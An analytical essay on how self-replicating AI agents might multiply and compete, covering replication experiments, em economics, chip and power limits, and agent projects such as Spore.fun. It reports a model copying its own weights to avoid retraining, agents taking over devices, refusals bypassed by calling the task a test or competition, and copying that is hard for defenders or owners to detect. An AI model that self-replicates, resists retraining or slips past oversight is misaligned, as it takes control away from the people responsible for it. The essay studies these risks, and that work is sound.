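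Anthropic likewise describes its result as an upper bound on real-world success. But its shortcut was somewhat realistic, since some of the television boxes in Kimwolf left the factory with the same weakness as the simulated devices, according to Volny.centrum.cz.

A second objection is that copying an AI model is easy to notice. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that replicating a full language model is nothing like sending a small worm across a network. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that their agents varied the method from run to run, so defenders have no fixed pattern to look for. This reply is more convincing for data centres than for homes. A television box often receives gigabytes of video but seldom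 sends that much, and 15 boxes that share one model have to exchange data constantly. Anthropic also lists transfers of several gigabytes among the signs of an infection.

Few dispute that suitable hardware is scarce. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They expect this bottleneck to ease as capable models shrink and more people install such chips. Qwen3.6-27B already runs on one A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and it copied itself more reliably than the older model that needs two H100s.

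Scarce targets slow an agent's spread as well as limiting the total number of copies, as they do for worms that search at random. Palisade's simulation sets the time needed to find a target to zero. If an agent needed a day to find each suitable server, a copying time of 45 minutes would barely affect how fast it spread. A new model that can run on ten times as many machines would raise the maximum number of copies tenfold and could cut the search time to a tenth.

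### Being able to copy and tending to copy

The agents in these experiments copied themselves because researchers told them to. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to self-copy from the propensity to try, and they measured only ability. They cite UK AISI, which observed no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

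In other work, which the Palisade paper cites, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and came under operational pressure. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model copied its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In both cases the researchers created the situation that led to the attempts, so the percentages do not measure how often agents in ordinary use would try.

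Air and colleagues predict on theoretical grounds that agents' tendency to copy themselves will grow, because developers increasingly train agents to pursue long tasks, and an agent that keeps running and controls more resources is more likely to finish. Criminals are a more immediate source of attempts, since they can instruct an agent to copy itself. Refusals offer limited protection against them. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time in the first round of copying and never in the second, and describing the task as a competition or a safety test could get around its objections.

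Competition between types also depends on whether copies inherit the tendency to copy themselves. Agents with identical weights respond in the same way to the same situation, so if an unusual situation led one agent to copy itself, its copies might never encounter that situation and never copy themselves. In Palisade's chain, each agent passed on the original instruction along with the weights, so every new copy started with the same task as its parent. Agents made of text files could also carry such an instruction, and small edits to the files would create variants. *personality self replicators* warns that evolution could then make the problem escalate quickly, since variants that copy themselves more often would leave more descendants.

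## Copies that must earn their running costs

The agents in Palisade's experiment took over other machines and paid nothing for them. An agent that rents its hardware lawfully has to pay for it. If a copy earns more than it costs to run, its owner, or the agent itself, can afford to start another, but if it earns less, it stops when the money runs out. The number of copies then depends on the price of their work, which each additional copy lowers a little. The economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences in *If Uploads Come First* (1994).

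### Copying until pay falls to the running cost

Hanson wrote about uploads, computer models of particular human brains that are detailed enough to behave as the original person would. His argument requires only that a program can do a skilled job and is cheap to copy, so it also applies to AI agents.

In his example, an upload works as a contract lawyer. If a copy of her could earn enough for a tolerable life, she might agree to make one, even if the copy had to start out in debt for its hardware. The copy needs no upbringing or training, so it can start work immediately. She keeps making copies until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest level she will accept. Even if most uploads refuse, a few willing ones are enough to lower pay across the profession. A large fraction of contract lawyers end up as copies of the one who will work for the least.

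Suppose that N thousand copies do a certain kind of work and that each earns

w = 100/√N dollars an hour

With N thousand copies running, each earns w = 100/√N dollars an hour, so a thousand copies earn $100 an hour each. If running a copy costs c dollars an hour, adding copies is profitable as long as w is above c, so the number settles at N = (100/c)².

| Running cost per hour | Number of copies when pay equals cost | Total pay per hour |
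|---|---|---|
| $4 | 625,000 | $2.5 million |
| $2 | 2.5 million | $5 million |
| $1 | 10 million | $10 million |

Halving the running cost quadruples the number of copies and doubles their total earnings, but all of that money is spent on hardware. The speed of copying affects only how soon the number of copies reaches its new level. Going from a thousand copies to 2.5 million takes about 11 doublings, or ten hours at the pace of Palisade's simulation and 11 years at one doubling a year. Hanson expects growth to be slower than in the fastest case, because every job is a little different and new workers learn most of their job from colleagues.

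Hanson later expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em*, where "em" is short for emulation. Most ems in the book work nearly all the time for near-subsistence wages, and most are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. He gave Gizmodo a fuller formula for their pay: the hardware cost, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

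The training term makes it harder for rival types to coexist. Training that costs $10 million adds $10,000 per copy for a type with a thousand copies, but only $4 for a type with 2.5 million. Rarity is therefore a disadvantage, whereas coexistence requires it to be an advantage. Hanson also mentions that a large family of copies thinks alike, which may be a handicap in trades that depend on creativity and would help rare types.

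### Why human wages did not fall the same way

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall towards subsistence when population can grow faster than output. A review of Hanson's book, published on the economics website Econlib, calls this model a colossal failure for biological humans over recent centuries, but accepts that it could apply to minds that people can copy like software.

Slow reproduction accounts for part of the difference. Suppose demand for the work in the example grows by 3% a year, so the 100 in the formula becomes 103, then about 106. If the number of workers grows by 1% a year, their pay rises by about 2.5% a year. If anybody can add copies at any time, their number rises by about 6% a year and pay stays at the running cost. In this example, slow population growth gives every type, whether it reproduces quickly or slowly, a surplus it can spend on something other than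 offspring.

If hardware were scarce, that surplus would go to its owners rather than to the copies. With room for only a million copies, each would earn $3.16 an hour, but competition for places would push the rent up to $3.16 as well. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related point about wages in general. Adding AI workers lowers wages unless other capital or technology grows comparably, and the number of AI workers can grow at least as fast as factories produce hardware.

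Shulman and Bostrom also expect pay to fall toward the cost of running a machine, with natural resources as the eventual limit. They point out that this may be too little to sustain a human, or a digital mind running on outdated software.

### Which types can pay their way

Once pay has fallen to the running cost, small differences in cost determine which types remain. If one type costs $2 an hour to run and another does the same work for $1.90, the cheaper type keeps copying until pay falls to $1.90, at about 2.77 million copies. Every copy of the more expensive type then loses ten cents an hour. Pay plays the same role as the nutrient in the chemostat, where the strain that can sustain itself at the lowest concentration displaces the others.

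The cost of making a copy also adds to its hourly cost, spread over the time it works. If starting a copy costs $1 and it runs for a thousand hours, that adds a tenth of a cent an hour, so making copying cheaper would give almost no advantage. If it runs for only ten minutes, the same dollar adds $6 an hour. Cheap copying therefore matters most for types whose copies are short-lived.

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom argued that agents could lose out in this kind of competition if they spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as play or art, while others spend everything on staying competitive. In the example, an agent that gives a tenth of its time to a hobby earns $1.80 when pay is $2. It breaks even only if there are no more than about two million copies in total, and its rivals keep copying themselves past that number.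 Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this outcome.

A bounded agent can be as efficient as its rivals. Suppose one is, and that it wants a hundred copies and replaces any it loses. If it starts with 100 of the first thousand places, its share falls from 10% to 0.004% by the time there are 2.5 million copies, but it still has its hundred. It disappears only if its costs rise above its rivals', and because pay only just covers running costs, a difference of a cent an hour would eventually be enough.

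Expansion can also go too far. Hanson expects that uploads who copy themselves wildly because they like having many copies will become numerous for a while, then lose both wealth and population. If the copies in the example cost $2 an hour each and their number rose to ten million, together they would lose $10 million an hour. But the bounded agent would also earn only $1 an hour per copy during that time, so an expansionist type with large reserves could bankrupt it first and cut back later.

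Nor does it pay for a type to limit its numbers just to keep prices up. Hanson suggests that some families of copies might centralise decisions about making more copies. A family that controlled all the copies in the example would earn most with 625,000. Each would bring in $4 an hour, for a total profit of $1.25 million an hour. But outsiders could then profit by starting copies too, and once the total reached 2.5 million, the family would only cover its costs. If the outsiders began with a thousand copies and doubled once a year, the family would have a decade of profits. If they doubled at the pace of Palisade's simulation, it would have less than ten hours.

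### Living on owned assets

A bounded agent might not need to earn wages. Running one copy at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, which an investment of about $350,000 would cover at a 5% return. An agent that owns its chips is also safe from higher rents, because an increase makes its chips more valuable. Hanson similarly advises people to own assets such as shares and land. He expects total wealth to rise as wages fall, so owners could stop working and still get richer, and an upload who resisted copying could be effectively immortal.

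The owner's share of the total would still shrink. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year, but one reinvests everything and the other spends half its earnings. After 50 years the spender owns about 9% of their combined wealth. It is also more than 11 times as rich as it was, so it can support more copies than before unless their running cost has risen by more than 5% a year. Hanson describes people who choose this course as "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". Whether this counts as survival depends on what the agent wants. An agent that only wants to keep a hundred copies running can still afford them, but one that wants influence over what others do has lost most of it.

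Wealth is also a poor defence if the price of something an agent needs rises faster than the return on its wealth. If expansionist agents bid for all the available electricity, an agent that owns chips but no power supply again has to pay others to keep running. Chips also wear out, so the owner has to keep buying new ones at the market price.

The most serious weakness is that ownership works only if somebody enforces it. Shulman and Bostrom note that under ordinary democratic principles, prolific digital minds would form an enormous majority and could rewrite property rights. A public income would fail even sooner. A fund that can pay a million recipients $20 an hour could pay each only about two cents an hour after their number doubled ten times.

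As one remedy, they suggest the law could treat copying as it would presumably treat human reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or get a permit under a quota. An agent that copied itself might also have to share its vote with its copies.

A charge of 50 cents an hour on every copy would reduce the number in the example from 2.5 million to 1.6 million, but the type with the lowest running cost would still win. A quota for each type would limit the expansionist type directly and leave the others room to grow, which is the condition for coexistence in the Lotka–Volterra equations. The quota would be hard to enforce if a type could evade it by changing a few lines of code and registering as a new one. Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to forbidding them because a tax would slow the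 growth of total wealth less. The proceeds would go to those who would otherwise lose.

Shulman and Bostrom think a settlement generous to both humans and digital minds is possible. If digital minds that benefit greatly from resources received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, both could do extremely well by their own standards, because the total would be so much larger than today's. The difficulty is keeping the humans' share safe afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom suggest ensuring that a large majority of digital minds want to uphold the arrangement and would design their successors to do the same.

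### Copying in self-defence

A bounded agent could also decide to expand for as long as it has rivals. Copying costs it no more than it costs them, and it can use the extra copies to protect the few things it wants. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar idea, the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with the same resources and equally capable AI could use any strategy that an AI with harmful goals might use to gain lasting influence. If people begin with 99% of the resources, they should end up with roughly 99% of the influence. The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player cannot have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

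In the example, a bounded type that holds 100 of the first thousand places and copies as fast as its rivals ends up with 250,000 of the final 2.5 million. If its goals require the income of only a hundred copies, it spends 0.04% of its income on them and can use the rest to compete and defend itself, so a modest goal is an advantage here. Bostrom's hobbyist, by contrast, gives up a tenth of its income however large it grows.

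Defensive copying only preserves a type's existing share. A type that begins at one in a million stays there, and a type that begins late has to catch up with rivals that are copying just as fast. Defensive copying also fails if the bounded agent works under restrictions that its rivals ignore. If an agent has to wait a day for a person's approval while its rival doubles every hour, the rival grows by a factor of nearly 17 million in that day, provided there is hardware to fill. When the hardware is full, the delay matters much less, but any permanent expense, such as extra safety checks on each task, still raises the pay the agent needs to break even.

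The agent also has to care about the distant future. Christiano accepts that those who care less about it will have less influence over it. An agent whose goal is complete once somebody presses a button has no reason to defend anything afterwards, and an agent with instructions for the next week has little reason to build reserves for the next century.

Defensive copying also makes it harder to tell whether a copy is still bounded, because a bounded type expanding in self-defence behaves just like an expansionist one. If an error or an edit removes the limit from one copy's goals, its behaviour doesn't reveal the change, and it is at no competitive disadvantage. When the other copies judge that they are safe and stop expanding, the altered copy and its descendants continue. The more copies the defence requires, the more chances there are for such a change.

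### Spore.fun: thirteen offspring and one survivor

Several small projects have made agents' survival depend on their own money. In one early version, *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), programs sold images of themselves for cryptocurrency, and those whose images sold at high prices could afford more offspring. On 25 December 2024, Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun, whose agents ran on language models and traded in real markets. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the project for four months.

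Each agent first issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose price depends mostly on jokes and publicity. It promoted the coin on the social network X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to delete itself.

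The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one, so offspring per parent rose from two to three, then fell to 0.67 and 0.25. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were gone. The original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet and a coin valued at $1.1 million.

Copying worked every time an agent met the target, but buyers lost interest in the coins. Speculators had put a lot of money into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as these appeared, while later offspring arrived in what Hu and Rong call a "meme-coin winter". None of this money paid for useful work, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can earn its running costs from customers. It did show that a population can shrink even when its members reproduce within hours, if the income that supports them is falling.

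Rivals outside the population also took much of the money. Traders and automated programs known as snipers watched the agents' public wallets and bought up each new coin as soon as it appeared, which left little for anyone else. In response, the developers spread each launch over seven candidate coins, and later had agents start coins at random and abandon any that attracted suspicious buying. Without these changes the family would probably have ended sooner. The developers could also shut down any agent, and X could suspend its account.

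Adam and Eve nearly provided a test of restraint. They had identical code, but after about two weeks of different conversations on X, Adam was posting against human involvement in the design of its offspring and Eve was posting in favour of it. Tong turned this difference into two plans. Adam's descendants would launch coins quickly, without protection from snipers, and accept many deaths for a few very large successes. Eve's would cap each person's contribution and set aside fixed shares of their funds for trading and running costs. Neither line had any living members by May 2025, so the outcome does not favour either plan.

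### Agents that had to support themselves in 2026

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents memory, internet access, a means of payment and a budget that they had to maintain to keep running. The agents wrote essays, composed music and kept websites, but earned very little. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent named Sami. According to *OpenLife*, this was the first money any of the agents had made outside the tasks that the researchers assigned.

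Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that each agent started with $600 and that only Sami survived. Spread evenly over 85 days, $600 is about $7 a day, so the sale of the book would have paid for less than a day. At that rate of income, survival depends far more on the starting balance and careful spending than on earnings, and no surplus is left to pay for offspring.

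The agents also designed a copying rule that a bounded type could use, the "Escape Pod" protocol. It lets an encrypted copy of an agent move to a new machine only after the group has agreed that the old host is dead, so copying replaces losses without adding to the population. In the nest-box model, a type that followed this rule would keep its numbers steady only if it could always find a new place.

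Other projects include reproduction from the start. Conway Research published Automaton, open-source software for an agent that pays its own bills and copies itself. Automaton's slogan, quoted in COAI Research's *Position*, is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a possible population of such agents, in which each new agent earns money, adapts and reproduces independently. Agents have already completed paid freelance projects in animation, game development and architectural design, so they could earn income from customers.

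*Self-Sovereign Agent* also considers who should receive the offspring's earnings. If each copy keeps its own income, one that cannot cover its costs soon disappears. If they all pay into a shared pool, the successful copies can support the rest, and a less profitable type may last much longer than Hanson's argument implies. The developer who controls the pool can stop reproduction by withdrawing the money.

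### Agents that buy their thinking by the request

An agent can pay a company to run a model for it instead of renting its own chip, as the text-file agents described in *personality self replicators* do. Each is only about 50 kilobytes, so an ordinary small server can host one, and some companies offer such servers for free.

When copying is almost free, the number of active copies still depends on money. If a lineage can spend $100 a day on model use and each copy needs $1 a day, it can support a hundred copies, whether making one takes a second or an hour. The essay lists gig work, prediction markets, new crypto tokens, donations and scams as possible income sources. Many attempts to make money this way fail, but the essay expects agents to compete well on tasks they can do, because they can work for much less than a human.

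Agents made of text files can take work that would not cover the cost of renting a chip. Suppose a job brings in 20 cents and uses 5 cents' worth of a provider's model, and a small server costs one cent an hour. At one job an hour, an agent made of text files makes a profit of 14 cents an hour, while an agent that rents an A100 chip for $1.50 an hour to run its own model loses $1.30. Above about 30 jobs an hour, the chip becomes the cheaper option, if it can handle that many. The text-file agent could therefore persist where work is sparse and the chip-renting agent where it is plentiful, much like gleaners and opportunists among bacteria.

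This separation is only partial, because the provider's model runs on the same kinds of chip that the heavy agents need. Text-file agents share those chips with many other customers and use them only while thinking. If chips became scarce, the provider's prices would rise and the least profitable copies would stop running first.

A provider that recognises such agents can cut them all off at once, whereas Mirai's copies disappeared one device at a time. An agent could switch to another provider or to an open model, and according to the essay, this should become easier as more models become good enough for long tasks. Hosting companies and payment services could also intervene, but removals may not last. In 2021, police in eight countries seized servers of the malicious program Emotet and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

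## Chips and electricity as a limit on the number of running copies

Whether an agent takes over a machine, rents one or pays a provider by the request, its model has to run on a chip that needs power. The number of chips therefore limits the number of running copies, much as the number of nest boxes limits the number of birds. But the mix of models in a full data centre can change at any time, because the operator can stop one model and start another on the same chips, whereas the mix of birds in full nest boxes stays the same until deaths make room for new ones.

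### The stock of chips

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Because some chips are much faster than others, Epoch AI also measures the total in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 (*AI Chip Sales*). The total was also about 20 million in these units. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 16 million H100-equivalents were operating if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six.

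Epoch AI estimates that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it doubles every nine months. The number of agents in Palisade's simulation doubled every 53 minutes, about 7,400 times as fast.

Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, apply the nine-month doubling to the number of chips and estimate that there will be about 200 million by the end of 2028. This estimate may be too high, because capacity grows faster than the number of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% while their combined capacity doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

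The capacity to run agents has grown faster still. It rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold. Agents work with long texts, so they depend heavily on a chip's memory and connections, which have improved more than its arithmetic. By Epoch AI's index, one Nvidia GB300 can serve eight times as many agent requests as the older H200. However, the Russian news site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed in a test with the model Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's next generation will bring a gain of about 2.2 times instead of eight.

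Agents cannot speed up chip production by copying themselves. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make their fast memory, and only ASML builds the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand. Money also limits growth. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that this spending would have to more than double each year to quadruple the world's computing capacity annually. At that rate, it would exceed all of today's world output in less than seven years.

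### Electricity and the wait for it

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. A chip draws around 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling.

Drawing thirty gigawatts for a whole year would use 263 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The AI chips probably used much less than 263 terawatt-hours, because many arrived late in the year and few run at full load all the time.

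In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030 and that consumption by AI-focused ones will triple by then, growing about 25% a year. But if chip capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, power use will rise by about 86% a year, or 22-fold by 2030. Either the growth in chips will slow sharply or the IEA's projection is much too low. BusinessGreen's *Electricity use from AI data centres surged 50 per cent in 2025* reports that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% that year, a rate between the two.

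The IEA expects bottlenecks to hold growth back in the near term. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the delays for grid connections, transmission lines, transformers, gas turbines, memory and chip packaging on a scale that runs to six years. Some American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA estimate of 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity by 2030, which at the upper end could run nearly all the AI chips sold by 2025. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that power will not hold back the United States and that ASML's chipmaking machines will be the main constraint by 2030. On either view, the limit on the number of running copies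 rises over years.

### How many copies the chips could run

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has most of the data needed to estimate how many copies of one model the world could run. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second Kimi K2.6 could produce on all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, then lowered the result to match 111 benchmark runs of a nearly identical model. Kimi K2.6 is an open model with a trillion weights that take up 500 gigabytes. The chips, about 3.4 million of them in 48,000 racks, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI capacity.

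To convert tokens into copies, suppose that every copy writes continuously at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users will accept. Suppose also that every rack runs at full load and runs only these copies. With 1,000 watts per chip and the same 2.5-fold allowance for other equipment, the racks draw about 8.5 gigawatts.

| Text a copy reads for every 1,000 tokens it writes | Tokens written per second, all racks | Copies running at once | Copies per chip | Power per copy |
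|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 | 15 watts |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 | 50 watts |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 | 600 watts |

The last row resembles a long programming session, but its figure is probably too low for agents. It is based on a copy processing all 128,000 tokens from scratch each time, whereas an agent can keep most of its earlier text in memory. Agents also spend time waiting for programs to finish, and other copies can use the chips during that time.

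Other assumptions make the estimate too high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that chips assigned to running models are busy only 40% to 70% of the time. Companies also need chips for research and training, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. But Epoch AI expects the total for these and newer chips to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would raise the lowest figure to nearly 50 million copies by the end of 2026. The carrying capacity for a model of this size is therefore between tens of millions and several hundred million copies, and higher for smaller models.

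The number of copies a rack can run also depends on how slowly each copy can work and still be useful. Beyond a certain number of copies, the rack's total output stops rising, and each additional copy slows the others. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures the largest number of coding agents a system can sustain at an acceptable speed. If one type of agent can do useful work at 10 tokens a second and another needs 35, the same racks can hold up to 3.5 times as many copies of the first. In a crowded system, the first type could survive after its rival had become too slow to be useful, just as a bacterium with a low R* can live at nutrient levels too low for another.

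A rare model is also at a disadvantage because fewer copies share its hardware. To write each token, the chips read the weights from memory once, however many copies they are serving. By Epoch AI's formula, before the correction for real-world losses, a rack serving 100 copies with short texts spends about 9 milliseconds per copy on every thousand tokens. With 870 copies, it spends 1.5 milliseconds, so the model with fewer copies needs about six times as much hardware time per copy. Agents that use the same weights but follow different instructions can share these reads, so a rare type that differs only in its instructions avoids the disadvantage.

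### Ten thousand agents and one researcher

Crawley and Tanaka report that in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids flow. The same number of Kimi K2.6 copies, working with the longest texts in the table, would have needed about 2,400 chips and 6 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the capacity in the estimate. OpenAI's model is probably larger, so the real run may have used several times as much. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of a B200, the chip inside the GB200, at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, 2,400 chips cost about $550,000 a day.

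OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In May, Epoch AI calculated that $300 would buy about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, along with the text the model reads to produce them. At those prices, $2,400 a day pays for 13 copies of Opus or 66 of Kimi, each writing 35 tokens a second day and night.

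If all of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers spent that much on Kimi, they would need 69 billion tokens a second, nearly 12 times what the racks in the estimate could produce with texts of 25,000 tokens. With supply growing 3.4-fold a year, chipmakers would need two years to close that gap. *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their spending on coding agents about every month. Their spending can grow that fast only because they are a small group and can draw on existing hardware.

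Some forecasts don't account for the limit. Axios' *The bot population bomb* quotes the investor Rohit Krishnan, who expects the world to reach a trillion agents "very quickly". At 15 watts each, a trillion running copies of Kimi K2.6 would draw 15 terawatts, about four times the average world electricity use that the IEA's figures imply for 2030. Krishnan could still be right about agents that are idle most of the time, because an idle agent is only a stored file and some text.

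### A new model on the same machines

Slow breeding limits both a type's numbers and its share of the population, because a rare type has to grow from a few members, while a hardware limit restricts only the total. The Navier–Stokes agents would make up 0.07% of the 14 million long-text copies in the estimate. If every type could grow only as fast as the stock of chips, their share would stay at 0.07%. But if they took over machines from other models, they could reach half of the 14 million in nine or ten doublings, which would take about eight hours at the pace of Palisade's simulation.

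In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models. The site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 2% of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025. The deal shifted this capacity from xAI's models to Anthropic's without adding any chips or power.

Loading a new model takes little time. Kimi K2.6 is 500 gigabytes, so it reaches a rack in 40 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If each rack with the weights copies them to one other rack at a time, half of the 48,000 racks have them after about ten minutes. An operator may not need to load anything, because a GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and can keep several such models ready, switching between them from one request to the next.

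The time a new model needs to reach half of the world's capacity therefore depends on what else has to happen first.

| What the new model has to wait for | Assumption | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the weights | operators agree to switch every rack | about 10 minutes |
| One-year contracts to expire | end dates spread evenly, fixed stock | 6 months |
| Two-year contracts to expire | the same | 12 months |
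| New chips to equal the old ones | only new chips run the new model | 9 months |
| Old chips to wear out | six-year life, ages spread evenly, fixed stock | 3 years |

If the new model takes over both the expiring one-year contracts and all the new chips, its share reaches half in about four months. A growing stock of chips therefore makes an established type's share fall faster, and the share falls even if that type keeps every machine it has.

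### What slows replacement

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An owner can keep running its own model even if a rival would pay more for the machines, but it can also replace a model everywhere at once. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the operating stock. Unlike birds competing for nest boxes, which have no central control, those five developers could each decide to change what runs on their share.

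Long-term rental contracts slow competition for chips between companies, but not between models of the same company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as renting mostly on long-term contracts, so it keeps the same chips for several years. Anthropic cannot take these chips while the contracts last, but OpenAI can switch any of them from one of its models to another. Other customers commit for less time, renting B200s by the hour or for one or two years, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026).

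A long contract also protects its holder from rising prices, which have displaced weaker users in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Suppose an agent earns $6 an hour from a chip that cost $4 an hour to rent in January. After a 120% rise, the chip costs $8.80 an hour, and an agent that rents by the hour has to stop. An agent with a two-year contract at the old price still makes $2 an hour. Many renters have contracts at old prices. Those who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years now pay less than the market rate, according to *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. But a renter who is allowed to sublet the chip would earn more by renting it to a rival, so the contract protects an agent only if the agent's owner wants to keep it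 running.

The size of the price rise is uncertain because measures of the price differ. In mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised price, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius was charging $4.50. But Epoch AI had predicted that prices would rise back in May, when demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. It expected large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

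Smaller models can also run on some chips that are impractical for larger ones. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can barely run Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. For work with long texts, however, these older chips are expensive for what they do. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists Nebius's rates as $5.40 an hour for an H200 and $9.50 for a B300, the chip inside the GB300. The newer chip does up to eight times the work by Epoch AI's index, for less than twice the price.

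Operators also choose what to run for their own reasons. Around mid-2025, Meta used about half of its AI chips to select posts and advertisements rather than to run its most advanced models, according to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI. Anthropic reduces customers' quotas at peak hours, which limits its agents when they could most easily use more hardware. These choices can change quickly. For example, Meta began to shift its priorities towards frontier models in late 2025.

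Companies that spend their revenue on hardware can increase their share of the world's compute despite these limits. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The hardware limit would slow their growth only after they had displaced most other users, when their compute could no longer grow much faster than the total.

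### When the limit takes effect late

A full rack immediately prevents another copy from running, but other limits take effect later. An owner may check the budget once a day, or learn what the agents have spent only when the bill arrives. In the meantime, the copies can multiply far beyond what the budget supports.

An equation by the fisheries biologist William Ricker shows what such a delay can do. It calculates the population in steps, and the growth in each step depends on how crowded the population was at the beginning of that step:

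N' = N · e^(r(1 − N/K))

Here N' is the population after the step. With r = 3, a small population grows about 20-fold per step. If K is 1,000 and the population starts at 100, its next four values are about 1,488, 344, 2,462 and 31. In the first step it grows as though there were plenty of room and ends up far above K. It then shrinks so much that the next increase is even larger. These numbers illustrate the mathematics and do not come from observations of AI agents.

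The population settles at K if r is below 2, but not if r is above 2. If it is a small distance d from K, it will be about (1 − r)d away after the next step. With r = 0.5, the distance halves each time. With r = 3, it becomes −2d, so the population lands on the other side of K, twice as far away.

The value of r depends on the length of a step as well as the speed of copying. For agents that double every 53 minutes, r reaches 2 when a step lasts about two and a half hours. The stock of chips doubles every nine months, so a step would have to last more than two years for r to reach 2. An owner who checks spending once a day therefore checks often enough to control chip purchases, but much too rarely to control agents that copy themselves every hour, unless something else stops the agents first.

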